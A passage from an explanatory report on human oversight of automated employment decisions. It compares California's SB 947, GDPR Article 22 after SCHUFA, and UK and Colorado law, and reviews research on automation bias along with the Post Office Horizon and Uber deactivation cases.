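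In his veto message, Newsom accepted that unregulated use of these systems could harm workers. He objected that SB 7 required notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and that its rule on customer ratings would take away a useful way of rewarding good employees. National Law Review's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers to Provide Notice* (2025) reports that he also wanted to see how well the state's new regulations worked before adding a statute. SB 947 meets the first two objections by dropping the notice before use and the rule on ratings, but it does not meet the third. The Business Software Alliance pointed out that the act would take effect only six months after businesses had to comply with the privacy regulations, too soon to learn much from them. According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), the governor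 justified the new laws by saying that AI should not advance at the expense of workers and their families.

The unions' case is based on the harm of losing a job because of an unchecked error. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, argued in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) that a human should oversee any decision that affects a worker's pay or livelihood. McNerney, who wrote the bill, said software errors had led to some mistaken dismissals. A coalition of unions and privacy groups also cited Resume Builder's loosely worded survey as proof that managers let AI make final decisions, but the argument for oversight does not depend on how common the practice is. Reading a worker's personnel file before dismissing them is a small precaution if the file can plainly show why a rating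 is wrong.

Business groups mostly objected to the bill's cost and reach. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). A coalition led by the Chamber told the Assembly committee that even the smallest employers would face expensive lawsuits over any misstep, and that the bill could discourage tools that help reduce bias. The Business Software Alliance added that the bill's definition could cover ordinary analytics software. In *Veto Request*, Senator Choi (2025) had complained that SB 7 regulated decisions in which a human was already involved, yet allowed unions to bargain the rules away.

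Several of these criticisms apply less to the narrower enacted version, which requires review only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone and relies primarily on the software. An employer that uses analytics as background therefore has little to do. The complaint that the threshold is undefined is still sound, and the small employers in the Chamber's argument are the least able to pay lawyers to interpret it.

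### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

In the EU, by contrast, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

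Read literally, Article 22 applies only at the last degree of the scale. An employer might seem able to avoid it by having a human approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's data protection authorities have said in guidance that token human involvement is not enough, but for years it was less clear how Article 22 applied when one organisation produced a score and another acted on it.

The Court of Justice of the EU addressed that situation in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it outlined its method but kept the weights of the factors secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

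The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that the person's protection would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender could not explain how the score was produced because it did not know, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to explain it under the rules on automated decisions.

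On the reliance scale, the Court extended Article 22 from sole reliance to something close to primary reliance. It did so by treating the agency's fully automated scoring as the decision, even if a bank employee later signed the refusal. The judgment therefore places duties on the producer of a score, whereas SB 947 places them on the employer that uses it.

The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning could well apply to a firm that scores job applicants for employers who nearly always reject the low scorers. However, many recruitment vendors process applicants' data only on the employer's instructions, in which case the employer would be the one that has to comply. It is also unclear how the reasoning applies when one department produces a score and another in the same company uses it. "Draws strongly" is no more precise than "primarily relies", but the facts of the case suggest that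 one practical sign of such reliance is an outcome that almost always follows the score.

### The British and Colorado thresholds

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. A manager's approval of a score without thinking about it would therefore probably not count as meaningful involvement.

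The larger change is that British law now allows most solely automated decisions, whereas EU law prohibits them, with listed exceptions. Under British law, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The SCHUFA judgment does not bind British courts, because it came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account.

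Colorado's 2024 AI Act also covered lower degrees of reliance. It applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in important decisions, including employment decisions, and defined this as output that assists in making a decision and is capable of altering the result. A score that a manager merely considers could meet that definition. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. The new test appears to be whether the output materially influences the decision, which would still cover output that is not the primary basis for it. Because Colorado has revised its law so often, an employer there should check the current text before adopting any threshold.

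| Rule | Decisions covered | Degree of reliance at which its main duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| California's civil rights regulations | Hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and other employment benefits | Considered |
| Colorado's replacement law | Important decisions, including employment | Apparently between considered and primary |
| SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Primary |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Sole, or close to primary where a third party draws strongly on a score |
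| California's privacy regulations | Hiring, pay, promotion, suspension and dismissal | Sole |
| UK provisions of 2025 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Sole, including token human involvement |

All these rules protect individuals, so a supplier that is a company has to rely on its contract and on purchasing law, such as the US rules on supplier scores in defence contracts. A self-employed supplier has rights under the GDPR as an individual, but SB 947 protects her only if she counts as an employee.

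### The manager who sees 20 of 400 applicants

Suppose a tool ranks 400 applicants, and the hiring manager reads only the top 20 files before appointing someone. On the scale of reliance, she at most considered the ranking when assessing those 20 people, but she relied solely on it to reject the other 380.

SB 947 does not help the 380 applicants because it covers discipline and dismissal, not hiring. SB 7 would have required the employer to tell them that it used such a system, but its ban on sole reliance did not cover hiring either.

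The privacy regulations seem to fit the case better, because they cover hiring and nobody examined the 380 applications. The employer would have to give notice beforehand and generally let applicants opt out or appeal to a human. For a human to count as involved, the regulations require that person to analyse information relevant to the decision. The manager did not look at any of the applicants she excluded by stopping at 20, though the employer might argue that she was involved because she chose where to stop and could have read further.

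The same argument would probably fail under Article 22. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the article covers. The employer might instead claim that the ranking was necessary for entering into a contract. Data protection authorities accept in their guidance that this may be true when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but people could read 400. In the UK, the employer could use the ranking to reject people if it provided the required safeguards. An applicant can use those safeguards only if she learns that software rejected her, so the employer's duty to tell her matters most here.

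### The manager who reads a summary of the complaints

In the second case, customers have sent 60 complaints about an employee, and a language model condenses them into half a page. His manager issues a formal warning after reading the summary but none of the complaints. No score or threshold is involved, and she makes the decision herself.

Whether SB 947 applies depends on whether a prose summary is a "simplified output". The wording gives some support for counting it as one, because a summary is a simplified version of its source and the word "including" suggests that scores, classifications and recommendations are only examples. National Law Review describes the definition as reaching "well beyond generative AI", which assumes that it covers some generative tools. It would also be strange if an employer could avoid the act by replacing a rating of "poor" with a paragraph that says the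 same thing.

On the other side, the three examples in the statute are all brief verdicts, and courts often interpret a general term in light of the examples next to it. The Assembly committee described these systems as typically using predictive AI, which it contrasted with generative AI that produces detailed text. The act defines a system's output more broadly, as "any information" it generates, but that definition applies only once the tool qualifies as an automated decision system. An employer could also argue that a neutral digest is a "compilation of data", which the act excludes.

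A plain summary of the complaints could therefore fall on either side of the line. The answer is clearer if the summary calls the complaints "serious" or suggests a warning, because it then contains a classification or a recommendation. Many summaries do this in passing, and a manager may not notice that the description now includes a judgement.

If the act does apply, the manager's reliance is at least primary. She used her own judgement about the penalty, but everything she knew about the complaints came from the summary. Someone would have to corroborate the decision. Checking the data behind the output would work well here, because reading the 60 complaints would expose anything the summary left out or made up, though it would not show whether the complaints were fair. The act lists customer reviews as possible corroboration, so an employer could support an assessment drawn from customers'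 opinions with more customer opinions.

European law is less likely to cover this case. A human decided on the warning, so the decision was not solely automated in the ordinary sense. Applying SCHUFA here would mean treating a half-page written summary like a probability of repayment. The British test leaves more room for argument, since a manager who saw none of the original complaints may not have been meaningfully involved. A summary that evaluates an employee's conduct could also count as profiling.

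### The score that only opens an investigation

Finally, suppose software gives an employee's expense claims a high fraud score. Under company policy, a score can be grounds for an investigation but not for a penalty. An investigator finds two forged receipts, hears the employee's explanation and recommends dismissal. The manager agrees because of the receipts.

The company relies little on the score when it dismisses the employee, because the receipts would justify the decision whoever had found them. It may rely on the score entirely when choosing whom to investigate, if it investigates everyone above the threshold and nobody below it. Under SB 947, that choice probably falls outside the rules on reliance, because opening an inquiry is not normally a disciplinary decision. Suspending the employee during the inquiry might be one. The prohibition on predicting that workers will exercise their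 rights and acting against them could apply from the start, for example if the score rose because an employee had complained about unpaid wages.

The dismissal is also hard to classify because the threshold is undefined. If "primarily relies" refers to how much weight each reason carried, the employer can argue that it relied mainly on the receipts. If it means that the dismissal would not have happened without the software, the employer relied primarily on the score, because nobody would have investigated without it. The first reading seems more natural, but the employer would need to show that the investigator's findings were enough to justify the dismissal without the score.

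Article 22 and its British successor would apply to opening an investigation only if doing so significantly affected the employee. A discreet check of receipts probably would not, but a long suspension that colleagues know about could. The dismissal clearly did, but a human made that decision on evidence that the software did not produce.

This leaves two groups with little protection. The first is employees whom the company investigates and clears. In the supplier example, only 27% of flags were correct, and at a similar rate here, most investigations would involve people who had not committed fraud. The second is employees whom the company punishes while colleagues who did the same thing escape because the software gave them low scores. The evidence in each case may justify the dismissal, even if the software's selection of whose receipts to examine was unfair. None of the reliance thresholds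 deals well with that unfairness, because detecting it requires comparing the people the software selected with those it passed over. California's civil rights regulations could apply if the pattern followed race, sex or another protected characteristic.

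## Why assessments go unquestioned

A rule that requires human judgement achieves little if the human nearly always agrees with the software. Experiments suggest that people often follow a tool's advice when they should not, but also that they reject good advice. Which mistake is more common depends on the tool, the task and the manager's organisation.

### Automation bias and other reasons to agree

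Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should prompt doubt. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission means acting on wrong output, as when a manager dismisses a customer service agent because the tool rated her productivity as low, although her leave certificate is in the file. An error of omission means missing a problem that the tool did not flag, as when a buyer reads a supplier's alarming accounts but renews the contract because the tool raised no flag.

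Agreeing with a tool is not in itself a sign of bias, because a manager may have other reasons for doing so.

| Reason for accepting a rating | What the manager believes | What an observer would find |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | The rating is probably right, and its past results support this | She departs from it when the file contradicts it |
| Saving effort | The rating is probably good enough | She never opened the file |
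| Automation bias | The rating is right | She saw contrary evidence and gave it too little weight |
| Fear of blame | The rating may well be wrong | She had doubts but did not record them |

In the example of 10,000 suppliers, almost none of the unflagged ones failed. A buyer who renews their contracts after a brief look will occasionally be wrong, but she has good reason to trust the tool. She would have much less reason to drop every flagged supplier, since most of the flags were false alarms.

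Saving effort and automation bias are harder to tell apart, and both can affect the same decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Tiredness and distraction probably add to the problem. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about. The 2026 paper adds that language models supply fluent explanations, which make their advice more credible. A well-written paragraph under a score of 42 may therefore persuade a manager even if it adds no evidence.

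A manager who fears blame may follow a rating that she thinks is wrong. If she dismisses the agent and the rating proves mistaken, she can say that the system misled her. If she overrides the rating and the agent then performs badly, she has to defend her own judgement. The safety report notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with how accountable people are, but accountability could reduce the bias or increase it. Managers have a reason to check the rating if they must answer for the quality of the decision, but a reason to agree with it if they must answer only for their overrides.

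### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether biased recommendations change whom people choose. They used data from 528 people recruited online in the United States, from the general public rather than personnel departments. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so the researchers could discard rounds in which a participant was not paying attention.

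The first round had no AI. In later rounds, participants saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI tool but that the researchers had set. Some recommendations were balanced, some leaned towards one group at rates based on tests of real language models, and some included only one group. Participants had to pick three people, so their choices nearly always had a majority from one group, and the researchers recorded which.

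| Candidates the tool recommended | Chance of a White majority, high-status jobs | Chance of a White majority, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One White, one not | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White | 75% | 70% |
| Only White | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly not White | 25% | 23% |
| Only not White | 9% | 14% |

Across 1,526 rounds, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the tool's recommendations when its bias was moderate, and participants resisted only slightly when the bias was extreme. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant often followed them. Among those who called them poor, a tool that recommended only non-White candidates for a high-status job still reduced the chance that they chose mostly White candidates by 44.6%.

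The design partly explains the size of the effect. The four main candidates were about equal, so participants could reasonably use the tool's advice to break a tie without choosing someone worse. The tool also never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the experiment can't show how many people would have accepted a clearly worse recommendation. It does show that a human reviewer may not remove a tool's group bias. When candidates are equal, no single decision looks wrong, and the bias is visible only across many decisions. Case-by-case review is therefore a weak check wherever many applicants are nearly equal.

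### Recruiters with better and worse tools

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that replacing a poor tool with a better one can backfire, because people check less when they expect the tool to be right. His mathematical model gives a recruiter one point for a correct decision and deducts c points if she checks the candidate properly. He assumes that a proper check always reveals the truth. Suppose that, after seeing the tool's assessment, she thinks the candidate is suitable with probability p. If she does not check, her expected score is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If she checks, she is certain to be right but scores only 1 − c. She therefore checks only when p lies between c and 1 − c.

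Suppose a recruiter earns 1 point for a correct decision and none for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 points whenever she checks the tool's assessment. A weak tool leaves her 80% sure, so she checks every candidate, makes no mistakes and earns 0.9 points each time. A better tool leaves her 92% sure, so she stops checking, is wrong 8% of the time and earns 0.92 points on average. She is better off, but the employer gets more mistakes. This isn't automation bias, because she has judged the evidence correctly and is skipping checks to save effort. A warning about bias would not change her behaviour.

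Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters through an online platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD skills survey, so he could check every decision against the applicant's actual test result. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, a tool that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a benchmark that was always right. He told them how accurate their tool was and used 12 of the applications as practice, with feedback. The main results cover the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

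| Tool | Accuracy of the tool alone | Accuracy of recruiters using it | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 19 |

The results of this experiment do not clearly show that good AI makes recruiters careless, although people often cite them as proof. Recruiters with the better tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, while those with the weaker tool took ten seconds longer. Accuracy differed by about one percentage point between the weaker and better tools, which could easily have arisen by chance. The gap was larger only on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, and even that gap was of borderline statistical significance.

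Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers, that recruiters relied on the better tool too little. It would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the tools differed in more than their accuracy figures. For example, past performance was described as "very well" instead of "well", and this wording may have affected the recruiters' effort. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

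His criticism is persuasive for this task, where the recruiters had one measurable goal and little information that the tool lacked. But a manager appraising her own staff may know about the medical leave. Dell'Acqua's argument about effort matters more in her case, because the benefit of involving her depends on whether she looks for information the tool lacked.

### Whether people and AI do better together

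A single experiment with an uncertain result cannot settle whether combining people with AI helps. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most were from before language models became common at work. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations to combine results from tasks with different scoring.

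People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose between set options, as a manager does when shortlisting or rejecting an applicant. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain of 0.19, though this could have been chance.

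A vendor could accurately cite these results by comparing the manager with her earlier, unaided self, and a sceptic could do so by comparing her with the software running alone. For many employment decisions, running the software alone is unlawful or unacceptable for other reasons, so the vendor's comparison is often more practical. The sceptic's comparison still matters when an organisation claims that human review corrects the tool's errors.

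When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, they fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments by another team, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the tool. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

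A recent reanalysis suggests that part of this disappointing result came from how researchers set up the experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported the experiments. Only ten included conditions in which participants learnt whether their decisions had been right. With that feedback, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12 standard deviations. Without it, they did slightly worse, by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its advice, the gap widened to a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so some other feature of those ten papers may explain the difference.

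If Berger and colleagues are right, hiring is a particularly poor setting for learning when to trust a tool, because employers rarely find out about their mistaken rejections. A purchasing department is somewhat better off, because it will eventually hear that a supplier has become insolvent, at least if it kept that supplier. In either case, a manager who has used a tool for years may have grown confident in it without getting any evidence about its mistakes.

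### When people ignore good advice

The opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, is to reject an algorithm's advice even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, whose 2015 experiments Dell'Acqua cites, found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. They later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output slightly. Dell'Acqua's own recruiters also showed this aversion, as those with the perfect tool followed it only about 85% of the time even though they knew it was right in more than 99% of cases.

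*Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. A risk analyst who finds nothing wrong with most flagged suppliers may start closing flags unread, including some that are right. She may also never question the tool when it raises no flag, because unflagged suppliers rarely fail. An overall measure of her trust in the tool would then hide that she relies too little on its flags and too much on their absence.

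Experience also encourages people to judge independently of the AI, which can help or hurt. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with more experience of hiring or of AI advice accounted for most of the gain from the weaker tool. They gained less from the perfect tool than their less experienced colleagues did, apparently because they departed from its advice more often. These comparisons rest on small groups, so they are only suggestive.

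The same person can therefore rely on a tool too little at one time and too much at another. A manager may dismiss a tool in January because of one memorable error, then approve its ratings unread in December, when forty appraisals are due. She is perhaps most likely to rely on it too little when she has seen it fail, feels expert or has a personal stake in the case. She is more likely to rely on it too much when she is busy, the cases look alike and she never hears about the mistakes, which is usually the situation in large-scale screening.

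### How organisations discourage doubt

Whatever its policy says about human judgement, an organisation can make it sensible for staff to accept AI assessments without question. The simplest way is to give them too little time to check. If a proper check of a flagged supplier takes an hour, the 670 flags in the supplier example need about 17 weeks of full-time work. An analyst who has four weeks can spend 14 minutes on each. She will probably read the tool's summary and look only for obvious contradictions, so her agreement is not evidence that the flags were right.

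Procedures can also discourage people from questioning assessments. Suppose a manager can accept a rating with one click, but has to write a justification and get a director's approval to change it. Each requirement is reasonable on its own, since overrides can also be careless or biased, but together they make accepting a rating much easier than challenging it. The organisation now presumes that the system is right, and the manager has to prove otherwise, often without access to the data she would need.

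Reliance on a tool can also weaken the skill needed to question it. Dell'Acqua cites Matthew Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery to support the claim that delegating too much leads to a loss of skill. Something similar could happen in recruitment, although the work is very different. A recruiter who has only ever seen the tool's top 20 of 400 applicants does not know what it rejects, and will struggle to recognise a good candidate whom it ranks low. The loss could be serious, because in the pooled experiments people and AI together outperformed either alone only where the people were better at the task than the AI. An organisation that lets its staff's judgement decline may keep paying for human review that no longer improves the assessments.

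### One vendor, many employers

The effects spread beyond one organisation when many employers use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject a suitable applicant who applies to each of them is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same tool with the same settings and she sends them the same CV, that chance is 20%. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but with a shared tool the same applicants are wrongly rejected by every employer.

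No employer would notice, since each sees only its own 20%. When one firm overlooks a good applicant for a reason peculiar to it, a competitor can hire her and benefit, but if every firm uses the same score, nobody hires her and nobody discovers the mistake. A supplier faces a similar risk if its main customers all buy risk scores from one provider. Losing several contracts at once could help make a false prediction of failure come true.

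Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes, because they set different thresholds and look for different things. Buying from different vendors may not help much. The nine language models that Pagan and colleagues tested ranked candidates in nearly the same order, so two products with different names could reject the same people, especially if they run on similar models. Human recruiters also share prejudices, so their errors were never fully independent. An advantage of a shared tool is that if somebody finds a fault, the vendor can correct it for every customer at once.

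### The Post Office and Horizon

For more than 15 years, Britain's Post Office treated figures from Horizon, an accounting program from the technology company Fujitsu, as proof of missing money. From 1999, Horizon recorded the transactions at each branch and calculated how much cash and stock should be there. It did not use AI or rate people. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as self-employed contractors, compared Horizon's figure with what they had. If they had less, Horizon showed a shortfall.

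A shortfall could mean theft, a mistake at the counter or a fault in the program, and the figure alone could not show which. The subpostmasters' contract made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office expected them to repay unexplained shortfalls as well. From 2005 they could not record a dispute on screen when they closed their accounts. To continue trading, they had to accept the figure and either pay at once or agree to settle it later. Those who objected had to ring a helpline, where staff told many of them that nobody else was having such problems.

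The Post Office could then use subpostmasters' signed accounts and repayments against them, because these looked like admissions. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, and their convictions seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable. The Post Office, which claimed to have lost the money, also investigated the suspects and brought many of the prosecutions itself. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

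Horizon showed many signs of error. In *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Fujitsu's engineers had recorded faults for years. They could also change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied. In 2010, Fujitsu and Post Office staff discussed a bug that had affected about 60 branches. A note of their meeting included a warning that telling branches about the bug could affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's data.

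The Post Office presumed that its Horizon program was right, so it treated each complaint as evidence about the person who made it rather than about the program. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. It had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a certain loss, and left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred.

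Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, covering the human impact and the compensation schemes (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). Some subpostmasters had to repay small sums, while others went to prison for crimes they had not committed. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that the inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The inquiry also concluded that Post Office bosses maintained that the Horizon system was accurate when they should have known it was faulty. By 30 September 2026 the compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion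 to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

The inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who knew what, and when. Its chair said in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), that the remaining five volumes were still some months from completion, and that he was writing to the people and institutions he expected to criticise so that they could respond. Those volumes may help establish how many of the investigators, lawyers and managers believed Horizon's figures, and how many had doubts but thought it safer not to raise them.

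## What makes a human review meaningful

Investigators and lawyers worked on the Post Office's prosecutions throughout, but they did not correct Horizon's errors. A review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the competence, access to source material, time and authority to change the result, and is not penalised for changing it. California's regulations and the EU's AI Act each require some of these conditions, and regulators have added others.

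### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulations apply when a business uses a system's output "to make a decision without human involvement", as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The regulations are unusually explicit about what counts as involvement. The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

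The reviewer must meet all three criteria. Otherwise, as the law firm Kegler Brown explains, the business has made the decision without human involvement. A review by a personnel officer who understands the score and reads the whole file, but cannot change the result, therefore does not count as human involvement.

Businesses have an incentive to claim that their reviewers meet the standard for human involvement, because meeting it exempts them from duties to give notice, offer an opt-out and explain the technology's logic. The California Privacy Protection Agency, in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), says it narrowed the definition of automated decision-making technology to focus on higher-risk uses, simplify compliance and match other jurisdictions more closely. It also deleted wording about evaluating the need for human involvement from the rules on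 risk assessments, and changed the rules to say that a business "may consider" training.

According to Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, a business whose reviewers fail the test must describe their role in its notice, for example where a reviewer lacks the authority to overrule the output. The business can avoid offering an opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human. That person must analyse the output and other relevant information, and must be able to overturn the decision, according to National Law Review.

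### The AI Act and regulators' guidance

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of all "high-risk" systems, including tools for recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers, however much weight the employer gives their output. The duties for these tools were postponed and now start on 2 December 2027. The employment category does not cover scores about suppliers that are companies.

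Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Either party can undermine the other's efforts. The employer's policy may forbid reviewers to use the override that the vendor built, or the vendor's tool may show an expert reviewer only a number.

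"Support" could include time, but neither the AI Act nor California's test sets a minimum duration for a review. Reviewers still need enough time for the task, since nobody can analyse a 40-page file in two minutes.

The EU's data protection authorities, in their guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, ask for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In 2019, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that reviewers must have the authority to override the system and added that they must be confident they will not suffer for doing so (quoted in Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019).

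In March, the ICO published draft revised guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), to explain the phrase "meaningful human involvement" in the UK's new law. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, reports that the draft requires the review to take place before the decision takes effect, and the reviewer to have training, the relevant data and the power to alter the result. Under the draft, designing the system does not count as involvement in its decisions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). An employer therefore could not count an analyst's work setting the system's threshold as human review.

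Many employers seem to fall short of these standards. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026) reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective oversight. The group was small and may not be typical, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

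### The Uber drivers' case

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether the human review Uber described was genuine. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), the drivers received a notice but had no personal contact with the company. They asked Uber for information about the decisions, relying partly on their GDPR rights over automated decisions.

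Uber replied that human teams had reviewed the cases and that it needed to protect its trade secrets, Personnel Today reports. A lower court had accepted the argument about human review, but the appeal court rejected it. Turner (2023), a barrister, quotes the appeal court's finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated. The court also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 a court penalised Uber for failing to comply.

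The Uber ruling depended on its facts and did not create a general test, but it suggests that an employer should be able to prove what its reviewers did. Uber said that people had looked at the cases, but this did not show that they could have reached a different result. Speaking to the drivers would have been an obvious way to get evidence that the fraud software lacked.

### How to test the five conditions

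An organisation can check each condition before it relies on a reviewer.

| Condition | Main basis | Practical check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | California, the AI Act, EU guidelines, the UK draft | Give the reviewer old cases with known errors and see how many she finds |
| Access to source material | California, EU guidelines, the UK draft | Ask her to open the records behind the output, and records the tool did not use |
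| Time | Implied by the duty to analyse | Time a careful review and multiply by the number of cases |
| Authority | California, the AI Act, EU and UK guidance | Find recent cases where a reviewer disagreed and see whether the result changed |
| Freedom from penalty | The ICO's 2019 guidance | Compare the pay, appraisals and workload of reviewers who disagree often and rarely |

A human review can fail because one condition is missing. A legislative analysis of SB 947 reproduced by GovBuddy describes a California software developer whose employer's system terminated him because of an error in its data. The system cut off his access to the office and his workstation without human intervention, and he lost three weeks' pay before the employer resolved the matter. The developer, Ibrahim Diallo, later wrote that neither his manager nor a director could stop the process. They knew he should still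 have a job but lacked the authority to overrule the system.

### Why corroboration needs independent evidence

Rereading the data behind a score can satisfy SB 947, but it does not help if the data are wrong. Evidence corroborates an assessment only if the evidence would probably have looked different had the assessment been wrong.

Suppose software flags 100 employees for excessive absence, and 20 of the flags are wrong. In five of those 20 cases, the software added up the timecards incorrectly. In the other 15, the totals were right, but the timecards recorded protected leave as absence. A reviewer who carefully rereads the timecards can find the five arithmetic errors, but she will confirm the other 95 flags, including the 15 wrong ones. Those 15 employees are worse off than before the review, because their employer believes someone has checked their cases. A reviewer who also looked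 at the leave records could find all 20 errors.

The same reasoning applies to a single disputed flag. National Law Review lists attendance analytics among the tools that SB 947 could cover. Suppose such a tool flags a warehouse employee for 12 absences in three months, above the threshold of eight, and she objects. To discipline her, the employer must believe that she missed 12 shifts, that she had no accepted reason, and that her absences deserve a penalty, but the timecards are evidence only about the first.

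| Evidence | Errors it could expose |
|---|---|
| Timecards | The software miscounted them |
| A dashboard built from the timecards | Almost none, because it repeats them |
| A supervisor's note that she is "often absent" | Some, if he wrote it from his own observation before seeing the flag |
| Door-entry records | The time clock failed to register her |
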